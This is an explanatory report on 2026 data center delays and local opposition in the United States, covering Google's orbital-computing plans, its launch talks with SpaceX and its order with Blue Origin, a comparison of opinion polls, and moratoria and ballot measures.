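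Sightline's totals may be too low. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that 8.9 GW became operational in 2025, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Sightline's figure was nearly 6 GW, but it excludes smaller and older projects, which could account for much of the difference.

A forecast by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, also suggests that the industry could grow considerably faster than a reader of Sightline's forecast would expect. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that 451 Research expected data centers' demand for utility power in 2026 to rise by 27.7% in Virginia, to 16.6 GW, and by 35.9% in Texas, to 13.5 GW, a combined increase of about 7 GW. If half of the American capacity in Sightline's forecast were delayed, only 6 GW would open in the entire country. The two measures differ, because demand also rises when an older data center installs more computers,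 and 451 Research's figures are also a forecast.

Developers announced 819 new projects from January to October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025, according to counts by the data company LandGate (Hispa, 2026, *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report*). Many of these will also miss their dates, and the share of announced capacity that runs late can rise even in a year when a record number of data centers open. To test the February forecast properly, Currence would have to publish the status of its original 140 projects at the end of December.

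## Google's launch talks with SpaceX, May 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 May 2026 that Google was in talks with SpaceX about a contract to launch satellites. It cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions, one of whom said Google was also talking to other rocket companies. SpaceX did not respond to the Journal. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, but a Google spokesperson confirmed the discussions the same day.

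Some later accounts described broader talks than the Journal had, which reported only that Google might pay SpaceX for launches. heise's *Google is also apparently interested in SpaceX data centers in space* described negotiations over bringing data centers into orbit. A Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), said Google was in talks with SpaceX to develop orbital data centers. Under a launch deal, SpaceX would put satellites into space for Google while the two companies prepared to compete in orbital computing.

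### What came of the talks

By early December 2026, no large launch agreement between Google and SpaceX had become public. SpaceX carried Google's first prototype in October, but on the kind of shared flight that customers can book from a price list, so the May talks were probably about something larger.

Google gave the larger order to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. According to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), a New Glenn rocket will carry several Google satellites in the first quarter of 2029, each with about as much computing capacity as one rack of servers. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) reported that Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the price.

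Blue Origin was a less obvious choice than SpaceX. It had suffered delays and an explosion on its launchpad in May, while SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. Google may have received a better offer from Blue Origin. Supporting a second supplier could also push SpaceX to lower its launch prices in the longer term. Google could still sign with SpaceX too, since Blue Origin has announced only one flight.

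### A rocket for satellites already planned

The simplest explanation for the talks is that Google planned to launch satellites and had no rocket of its own. Two prototypes built with Planet Labs were due to launch by early 2027, and Pichai had said that Google would "start scaling from there". A full cluster of 81 satellites would need far more launch capacity than the prototypes.

The Journal's article in To Vima notes that anyone who wants to launch satellites has to consider SpaceX. Even OneWeb and Amazon Leo, the main rivals to SpaceX's Starlink internet service, already rely on its rockets, according to Tokos. This is also consistent with Google talking to several launch companies and eventually choosing one other than SpaceX.

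It accounts for the talks, but not for Google's decision to put computers in orbit in the first place.

### SpaceX's share sale and Google's stake

SpaceX had reason to welcome a deal with Google that spring because it was about to sell shares to the public, and the Journal described orbital computing as central to its pitch to investors. SpaceX filed its public prospectus on 20 May, eight days after the Journal's report, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. The shares began trading on 12 June. The sale raised $75 billion and valued SpaceX at just under $1.8 trillion.

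That pitch depended heavily on AI. In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX estimated that the markets open to it were worth $28.5 trillion, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion. Rocket launches and other space services accounted for $370 billion, or just over 1%. Orbital data centers connected the rocket business to the much larger AI market, and a launch contract with Google would have shown investors that a leading AI company took the idea seriously. SpaceX already had some support of this kind from the AI company Anthropic, which had agreed the week before to rent computers at a SpaceX data center in Memphis and had expressed interest in working with SpaceX in orbit.

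Google also stood to gain from a successful share sale. Google executive Don Harrison sat on SpaceX's board. The company invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, heise reported, and owned 6.1% of it by the time of the talks. At the sale price, that stake was worth more than $100 billion. Every 1% rise in SpaceX's value would have added about $1 billion to the stake's value, roughly the list price of 14 Falcon 9 launches.

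Even so, Google's stake in SpaceX is a weak explanation for the talks. The companies announced no launch deal before the shares went on sale, when one would have helped the price most, and Google then gave its first large order to a competitor. Google also invested ten years before Suncatcher. Harrison's board seat may have made it easier to start talks, but it didn't give Google a need for satellites. The Journal's report came at a good time for SpaceX, but its sources are unknown, so the timing is not evidence that SpaceX arranged the story.

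### What SpaceX told investors about orbit

In its prospectus, SpaceX cited pressures on the ground as a reason for putting data centers in orbit. It wrote that data centers were growing much faster than electricity generation and "already imposing unsustainable strains on terrestrial power grids, supply chains, and the environment". American generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year over the next two years. SpaceX also cited the near-constant sunlight in orbit and expected computing there to shorten "time to power".

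SpaceX's construction record weakens the last argument. Its AI division opened the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days, inside a former factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. The division relies heavily on natural gas to power its sites. SpaceX expects to launch its first computing satellites "as early as 2028", so for now it can add computers much faster on the ground. Building in orbit would save time only once gas turbines, fuel or suitable sites became much harder to find.

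SpaceX aims to launch 100 GW of computing a year, about six times the data center capacity that Sightline counted as due worldwide in 2026. It estimates that this would mean carrying about one million tonnes to orbit each year. By the end of March 2026, it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. The current version of its Starship rocket is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so the goal would require 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day. A planned version with twice the capacity would halve that number. When SpaceX filed the document, Starship had made 12 test flights and had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit.

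Even one million tonnes a year may be an underestimate. That figure is based on a satellite weight of no more than 10 kg per kilowatt of computing, but Turyshev estimated 34 to 59 kg. At those weights, SpaceX would have to launch 3.4 to 5.9 million tonnes a year.

SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) had reported this warning from an earlier, confidential version of the filing on 21 April, three weeks before the news of Google's talks. The June version lists more specific problems:

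- SpaceX could not easily repair or upgrade computers in orbit.
- The satellites would wear out before the computers inside them, so SpaceX would have to keep launching replacements.
- The plan needed far more AI chips than SpaceX could obtain, and its proposed chip factory might not succeed.

Elon Musk had been much more confident in public. In January, he called building AI data centers in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years.

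US securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that SpaceX privately expects to fail. Musk's predictions need similar caution because the company was trying to sell shares. SpaceX's admission that the timeline for its 100 GW goal may be "difficult or impossible to determine" is the most useful one for anyone hoping that orbital data centers will relieve shortages on the ground. A developer can't cancel a data center on Earth without a dependable date for its replacement.

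### Fear of leaving orbit to a rival

Google may also have worried that SpaceX would control orbital computing if it worked. SpaceX told investors it was the only company able to solve the problem at scale in the near term. It expected its rockets to let it start using the newest chips before competitors without a launch business. It had also applied to a federal regulator to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centers.

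If SpaceX succeeded and Google had no satellites of its own, Google might have to rent computing in orbit from a competitor. Google was already about to rent computing on the ground from SpaceX, under a deal worth $920 million a month that The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reported in June. Tokos warns that the whole industry could become similarly dependent on SpaceX.

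This is a better reason for continuing Suncatcher than for starting it. Google announced the project in November 2025, about three months before SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, and Musk called space "obviously the only way to scale" AI. heise nonetheless described Google as jumping on a bandwagon. Google's engineers did know of smaller competitors such as Starcloud.

Others in the industry saw little threat from orbital data centers. In February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called data centers in space ridiculous under current conditions, citing launch costs and the difficulty of repairing chips there, according to heise. Analysts at Gartner advised companies to focus on expanding infrastructure on Earth. Google may have chosen Blue Origin to avoid depending on a competitor, but a lower price would explain the choice equally well.

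### Testing the link to land and power

Most coverage presented orbit as an escape from the limits on land and electricity. Many people in the industry share that view, and Tokos writes that several developers have pitched orbit as an answer to both grid constraints and community backlash. In November 2026, as midterm results showed wins for many candidates who had favored tougher rules for data centers, Musk posted, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now". Heatmap News' *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026) called the remark self-serving but said Musk might have a point. The post is evidence of how Musk promotes SpaceX's plans, but it doesn't explain why Google began its own a year earlier.

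The order of events is a better test of Google's motives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | South Dublin refuses Google's data center extension, citing the grid |
| 22 September 2025 | Google withdraws from Franklin Township, Indianapolis |
| 4 November 2025 | Google announces Project Suncatcher |
| 24 February 2026 | Sightline forecasts that 30 to 50% of 2026 capacity will be late |
| 12 May 2026 | The Journal reports Google's launch talks |
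| 13 May 2026 | Gallup releases its poll on local data centers |
| 19 November 2026 | Blue Origin announces Google's order for a 2029 launch |

Neither of the two famous numbers can have prompted Suncatcher. The Indianapolis defeat came too late, because the project already included a detailed design and radiation tests by then. The refusal in South Dublin and the long waits for grid connections in places such as northern Virginia came early enough to have prompted it.

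The dates are less informative about the launch talks, which were a separate decision. Sightline's forecast had been public for 11 weeks when the Journal's report appeared, so Google's managers could have known about it. Gallup had not yet released its poll, but after losing in Indianapolis they would have known about local opposition without it. Still, Google had announced its prototypes and its intention to expand well before the forecast, and it would have needed a launch company in 2026 even without delays to data centers on Earth.

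Pichai's timetable is also much too slow to help with the delays of 2026. His "decade or so" ends around 2035 if counted from the Fox News interview in November 2025, about the same year as in Google's cost model. Even the seven-year wait for power in northern Virginia would be over by then. The Blue Origin flight in 2029 will carry only a few racks' worth of computers, too few to replace even one of the sites Google has lost.

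A company might still start early because it expects these limits to get worse. Google first has to solve the remaining engineering problems, and if that takes ten years, a company worried about land and power in 2035 has to begin in 2025. A small research program could be worth its cost even if orbit never becomes the cheaper option, because it would give Google an alternative if towns and utilities refused more of its projects. The sharp rise in blocked and delayed projects in early 2026 made worrying about land and power more reasonable.

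This argument is hard to disprove, because almost any long-range project could be preparation for a future shortage. But if worsening conditions were driving Google, it would have reason to speed up, and there is little public sign that it has. The first prototype flew a few months before its deadline, but the next large launch is more than two years later. Google still called the project a "long-term moonshot" in *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026). Unfinished satellite designs or a shortage of rockets could also explain the slow pace.

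Because Google's own argument for Suncatcher starts from AI's electricity needs, concern about power is a more likely influence than concern about residents.

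## What the opinion polls measured, August 2025 to October 2026

The figure of seven in ten Americans opposing a local data center comes from one question that Gallup asked once, in March 2026. Over the next five months, other pollsters reported opposition ranging from 34% to 75%. Opinion hardened during that time, but differences in question wording and answer options also explain part of the range.

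### Gallup's question

Between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed, 48% strongly opposed it, 23% somewhat opposed it, 20% somewhat favored it and 7% strongly favored it. Gallup surveyed 1,000 randomly selected adults, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or slightly more after weighting.

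Gallup also asked about building a nuclear power plant, and 53% were opposed. Opposition has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking that question in 2001. Because the same people answered both questions in parallel wording, the comparison is more reliable than the 71% on its own. Gallup did not ask which of the two they would rather live beside, although some coverage implied that it had.

Majorities in every party were opposed. The parties differed more in intensity, with 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed. Women were also more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% to 43%). Total opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Each region's sample was a few hundred people at most, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Gallup found no meaningful differences by age, race, education or income,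 or between cities and the countryside.

In April, Gallup asked 2,054 members of its standing panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

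### Polls that repeated a question

Gallup had never asked about data centers before, so its finding of 71% opposition can't show a change. The apparent jump from 47% a few months earlier comes from comparing two different polls. The 47% is from Redfin's *Nearly Half of Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Neighborhoods*, which reports a survey of 4,000 people that Ipsos ran for the property company in November 2025. When Ipsos repeated the survey in May 2026, opposition had risen to 53%. The property news site Inman (2026) described this as a change over a year, but the surveys were six months apart.

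Some outlets wrongly credited Gallup's result to The Washington Post, which ran a separate poll with the Schar School at George Mason University. The Post and the school questioned 1,101 registered voters, all in Virginia, between 26 and 31 March and published the results in April. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) reports that 35% of Virginia voters would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% when the Post asked the same question in 2023. Among Democrats the share fell by 44 points, to 28%.

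In the same poll, 56% of Virginians still said data centers were good for job growth, but 57% said they were bad for home energy bills and 59% said they harmed the local environment. In Loudoun County, 51% thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, although the county had cut its property taxes by 30% over ten years. The Loudoun figure is based on 160 interviews and has a margin of error of about eight points.

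The climate and energy site Heatmap News has the best national record of the change in opinion. Its pollster, Embold Research, asked registered voters the same question four times between August 2025 and August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In the first poll, about 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August. The August poll reached 2,045 voters by text message and had a margin of error of 2.3 points.

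In October, Heatmap News found 71% opposed, down four points since August. That fall is slightly more than sampling error would usually produce, but one poll isn't enough to show that opposition had peaked. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November, doesn't show this either, because it comes from a different pollster.

Opposition also grew in other polls that repeated their questions. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) puts opposition to local construction at 26% of voters in March 2025, 52% in December 2025 and 65% in April 2026. Embold Research is part of Change Research, so these figures are not fully independent of Heatmap's. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

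Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

Young people may have changed their minds the most. In Redfin's November 2025 survey, half of millennials and 22% of baby boomers supported a local data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*. Gallup found no age gap in March. By the summer, Annenberg found 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. These figures come from three different surveys, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

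### Why the totals differ

The pollster Embold and the consulting group Public First ran polls on data centers on almost the same days in the second week of August 2026. Embold found 75% opposed. Public First found 46% opposed and 26% in support, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF, a think tank that argues for building more data centers, was Public First's partner in the poll.

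Other polls found levels of opposition between those two or below them. An Economist/YouGov poll found 60% opposed and 24% in support, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. The University of Virginia found 65% opposed, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, found more support than opposition, by 38% to 34%, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Napolitan News Service (2026) also found more support, by 49% to 40%.

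In the table, the fourth column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure and gives opponents as a share of the rest.

| Poll | Opposed / in support | Took neither side | Opposed, among those who took a side | Place named in the question | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August 2026 | 75% / not given | not given | – | near where you live | 2,045 voters, by text | News site |
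| Gallup, March 2026 | 71% / 27% | 2% | 72% | your area | 1,000 adults, random | Polling firm |
| National Security Institute, June 2026 | 65% / under 20% | over 15% | at least 76% | your local area | over 3,200 adults | University |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 61% / 14% | 25% | 81% | your area | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | University |
| Economist/YouGov, 2026 | 60% / 24% | 16% | 71% | your community | online panel | Magazine |
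| ITIF and Public First, August 2026 | 46% / 26% | 28% | 64% | your community | 2,007 adults, online | Think tank that favors building |
| Napolitan News Service, May 2026 | 40% / 49% | 11% | 45% | your community | 1,000 voters, online | News service |
| Milltown Partners, May 2026 | 34% / 38% | 28% | 47% | near your home | 6,872 voters, online panels | Adviser to AI companies |

Some poll results differ mainly because the pollsters handled undecided people differently. Gallup offered no neutral answer, so nearly everyone had to lean one way. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction. In surveys that overlapped in March 2026, Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%. Among people who took a side, the shares were 72% and 70%. Across the whole table, however, excluding undecided people barely narrows the range, because opponents are still a minority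 in the Milltown and Napolitan polls.

Strong opposition also varies less between polls than total opposition. Gallup put it at 48%, the University of Virginia at 45% and Annenberg at 44%. A Decision Desk poll covered by TechRadar (2026) found 69% opposed overall and 45% strongly opposed. Heatmap's figures were higher, at 55% in May and more than 60% in August. A cautious estimate is therefore that somewhat under half of Americans were strongly opposed by mid-2026. Another quarter of Gallup's respondents were less strongly opposed and might have chosen a neutral option if Gallup had offered one.

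Measured opposition also depends on the place named in the question. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 voters, 53% opposed data centers across the United States, 65% opposed them in their local area and 73 to 74% opposed them on property near their home. A poll about "your area" and one about "near your home" can therefore differ by eight or nine points even if their respondents hold the same views.

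Some pollsters described data centers before asking about them. Napolitan told people that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, education and telehealth, and did not mention AI, water or electricity. This description probably explains much of the 49% support it found. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology had YouGov tell 2,247 voters that a Microsoft site in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month (*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026). More than 60% then opposed a local data center, while Redfin's figure at the time was 47%.

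Clark and Halsey also tested whether context would soften reactions to these numbers. They told a third of the sample that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third that the electricity would power 100,000 homes. Neither comparison made much difference. Because everyone read the basic figures, the experiment can't show how much the figures themselves raised opposition.

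Milltown's result is harder to explain. The pollster asked about a site near the respondent's home, which should have raised opposition, and in the same month Heatmap found 70% opposed. Milltown interviewed extra voters in five states with current projects, though weighting should correct for that. The firm advises leading AI companies, so it has an interest in the subject. But it also found that 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one, a result its clients are unlikely to want. Part of the explanation may be that online panels often differ in who joins them.

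State polls vary in the same way. An Emerson College poll in April found that 55% of Ohioans opposed data center construction near them, while a Fox News poll of Ohio voters found that 65% opposed data centers built for AI, Pluribus News reported. Opposition in California and Georgia was 47%.

### The building or the technology

If people object mainly to water use and noise, a developer can offer a better design, but it is much harder to satisfy people who object to AI itself. Miquel Vila, who leads research at Data Center Watch, told Bove that many opponents with no data center nearby see stopping construction as a way to stop AI.

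A University of Virginia experiment supports this view. Researchers asked people to judge a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged the AI industry when asked about the data center.

Public First found a similar effect when it named a purpose. Americans favored building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but were split on ones for training AI models, with 31% in support and 33% opposed. When asked about local land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center, a result that the loss of farmland can't explain.

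Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering AI and to others as storing and processing information. Mentioning AI raised national opposition from 51% to 55% but barely changed opinion about local sites. The effect may have been small because many people already assumed by April 2026 that any new data center was for AI.

Annenberg's findings are stronger evidence that a general dislike of AI does not explain why opposition to local data centers rose so quickly in 2026, though it may add to the opposition. Opposition rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. Heavy AI users were more hopeful about its effects on the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, about the same share as everyone else.

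The shares of Americans who thought data centers raised electricity bills and depleted the water supply grew substantially between January and July, according to Public First polling reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*. These changing beliefs about local harm would explain the rise in opposition better than a change in views of AI. However, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers.

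### Opponents who do not live near one

In Milltown's survey, 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios. Bove's headline stated that only 8% of opponents live near one, but Milltown did not measure distance, and many people could live close to a data center without realizing it. The Pew Research Center estimates that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of at least one.

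The figure also doesn't show that neighbors are more tolerant. Bove reports that 8% of all Americans in the survey said they knew for sure that a data center was nearby. If the share is the same among opponents, they are no less likely than anyone else to know of one.

Pew found that living near a data center had little effect on opinion. According to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg survey, similarly concluded that people near proposed sites and people far from them were equally opposed. He therefore argued that the rise in opposition was not a case of "not in my backyard".

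Moving to a different town may therefore not help developers much. Pew found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but two thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Heatmap News' *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) shows that urban and rural residents were about equally hostile to data centers in August, with suburban residents slightly less so.

### From an opinion to a stopped project

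National opposition is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular proposal, because answering a poll takes much less effort than attending a hearing or paying for a lawsuit. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan in March 2026, but counted one county with a ban in Texas and 12 in Michigan. Its national sample of 2,187 would include only about 65 people from Michigan if it matched the population, so the similarity is approximate. Still, such a large difference in county bans probably has more to do with local politics and county powers than with opinion.

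The same survey suggests that many views were unsettled. When asked about a national ban, 45% of respondents were unsure, 35% were in favor and 20% were against. About 10% of the sample supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county.

Maine's moratorium on data center construction failed after the governor vetoed it, even though 72% of the state's voters opposed construction in a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll reported by Pluribus News. Opposition also does not necessarily decide how people vote. In Napolitan's May poll, 42% of respondents chose a candidate who wanted to build data centers and 41% chose one who wanted to ban them. By October, POLITICO found that supporting construction hurt candidates more than it helped. But Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably changed few votes in November.

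Local decisions depend on the much smaller group of people who attend public meetings. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings, which found that 90% of public comments on data centers were negative. That is well above the opposition in any national poll, because people who are angry about a project are the most likely to attend. Councilors deciding on a rezoning hear from those people, and a few hundred of them filled the chamber in Indianapolis.

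In February 2026, before most of the year's rise in opposition, Clark and Halsey doubted that this mattered much to the largest companies. They argued that these companies would rather expand existing campuses than look for new sites, and were more worried about getting a grid connection. Their argument may still hold for companies with plenty of land, but Google has also lost rezoning fights over new sites.

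### What people would accept in return

In June 2026 the University of Virginia asked the 2,642 people in its survey who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would gain their support. The median answer was $10,000 overall, $25,000 for households earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. Another 22% of the non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million.

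The researchers calculate that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about three quarters of what Google's first building in Indianapolis would have cost, but less than 2% of the $15 billion it has committed to its Missouri site. Paying the median amount would also fail to persuade about half of the non-supporters.

Heatmap's October poll of 2,500 voters was less encouraging for developers. It asked about a one-time cash payment and explicitly let people answer that no amount would be enough. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority chose that answer. Among those willing to take money, the median was again around $10,000, but this median describes a different group from the earlier one. In Heatmap's poll, fewer than a quarter of all voters would have accepted $10,000 or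 less.

People may also react differently to a real offer than to a survey question. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents $10,000 each for a project linked to Amazon, and residents compared the offer to a bribe. Some people who refuse money in a survey might accept a check, but others who name a price in private may not want their neighbors to see them take it.

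### Polling on data centers in orbit

Napolitan also asked about orbital data centers in its poll of 5 and 6 May 2026. After mentioning Elon Musk's suggestion that many data centers could be built in space within a few years, it asked how likely it was that *most* data centers would be in space rather than on Earth in ten years. 42% thought this very or somewhat likely, 45% thought it unlikely and 13% were unsure. The three-point gap is within the margin of error.

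Napolitan News Service's *25% Want Feds Deciding Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) reports that Republicans were more inclined to believe it, with 47% calling it likely, while 49% of Democrats called it unlikely. The summary presents the result as doubt about Musk's prediction, but Musk spoke of "many" data centers, and a person could agree with him while doubting that most would ever be in orbit. The question measured what people expected, not whether they would welcome data centers in orbit or prefer them to local ones.

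Politicians have nonetheless used local opposition to argue for orbital data centers. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, proposed putting data centers in orbit to avoid competing for land, water and grid capacity, according to Fox News' *New poll shows Americans' growing concerns about AI expansion efforts*. The article reports his proposal alongside a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their area and 79% wanted construction to slow down. Half of the opponents were mainly concerned about environmental problems, including energy and water use, pollution and noise. Moving data centers to orbit could spare towns most of these problems, but it would not satisfy people who want AI development itself to slow down.

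## Elections, moratoria and Google's response on the ground, May to November 2026

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 120 American data center projects in the first half of 2026, and in November voters in dozens of towns decided ballot questions about data centers. During the same months, Google rented ground-based computing capacity from SpaceX and tried to make its own data centers easier for utilities and towns to accept.

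### Two trackers that can't be added together

Data Center Watch counted the 120 disrupted projects, 75 in January to March and 45 in April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Together they were worth almost $200 billion. The total value fell to $68 billion in the second quarter, and the number of opposition groups hardly changed, going from 833 to 843. By this measure, the surge of early 2026 had slowed around the time of Google's talks with SpaceX. Even so, the projects disrupted in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments that the tracker began following that quarter.

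Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, keeps a narrower count of projects stopped by community opposition. It found 16 in July to September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the projects at $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

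| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | at least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2025 | Stopped | 7 | not given |
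| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding Relae's 16 projects to the 120 could count some twice, because a project that Data Center Watch lists as delayed in February may be one that Relae lists as stopped in August. Data Center Watch's first report counted the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Virginia as delayed, and the developer abandoned the project in July 2026. If Relae included it, it makes up nearly 40% of the $64 billion. A combined total would also mix projects that may still open with projects that almost certainly won't.

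Relae's comparison with 2025 doesn't show that cancellations were still accelerating by the fall. Fortune (2026) separately reported six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If the two counts use similar rules, there were far more cancellations in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but somewhat fewer than in the first quarter.

The dollar figures have also caused confusion. Johnson's article values all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. That can't be right if one quarter came to $64 billion, so "million" is probably an error for "billion." McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm alert, gives $64 billion as the value of projects blocked or delayed by August 2026. That matches Data Center Watch's total for 2023 to March 2025, so the firm was probably repeating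 an old number. Relae's $64 billion is a separate figure for a later period.

Meanwhile, US spending on data center buildings reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year, according to Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. This Census Bureau figure excludes servers and racks, so it isn't directly comparable to the announced values in the table, which usually include them. Most of this construction was on sites approved before 2026, so refusals that year would reduce spending only later. Vincent's account of CBRE's research already lists local approvals, alongside power and fiber connections, among the limits on building.

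### Moratoria before anyone applies

After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April, New York became the first state to impose one. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers new hyperscale data centers. By August 2026, McGuireWoods had counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states and bans or restrictions by more than 100 local governments.

Seattle's city council passed a one-year data center moratorium after four companies approached the city's utility, Seattle City Light, about building five large data centers. According to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash*, council members cited electricity costs, pollution and noise, and supporters wanted time to write safeguards. The following month, the council approved higher electricity rates for new data centers, to take effect when the moratorium ends. Seattle seems to expect that some of the five will be built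 and that the companies will pay more for electricity. Elsewhere in Washington state, Spokane and Federal Way passed one-year bans and Pasco passed a six-month ban, while Tacoma officials said their city code already kept data centers out.

Many of the newer moratoria came before any company had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months on 30 June while officials wrote land-use and environmental rules.
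- Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, passed a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

A Google proposal prompted one of these bans. On 16 June, Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. The Hermantown project had gone ahead despite a packed hearing the previous October. The moratorium doesn't affect that project, but it prevents Google and other developers from building in Superior for a year. Counts of blocked projects miss this effect because no developer had a project in Superior.

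Some local restrictions are weaker than they look. Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution in August that opposes data centers and calls for more study of their effects, but Data Center Watch does not describe it as a ban. Hill County, also in Texas, rescinded its ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Fortune reported that construction in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a vote against the project. A moratorium helps residents most where the local government clearly has the power to pass one and the developer has no approval yet.

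### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored restrictions in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town had voted in favor of data centers.

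Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them completely. The two kinds of ban have much the same effect on AI, because a 25 MW site would have a fortieth of the power of the 1 GW campuses that the largest companies are building. A site that size could still serve a hospital group or a regional business.

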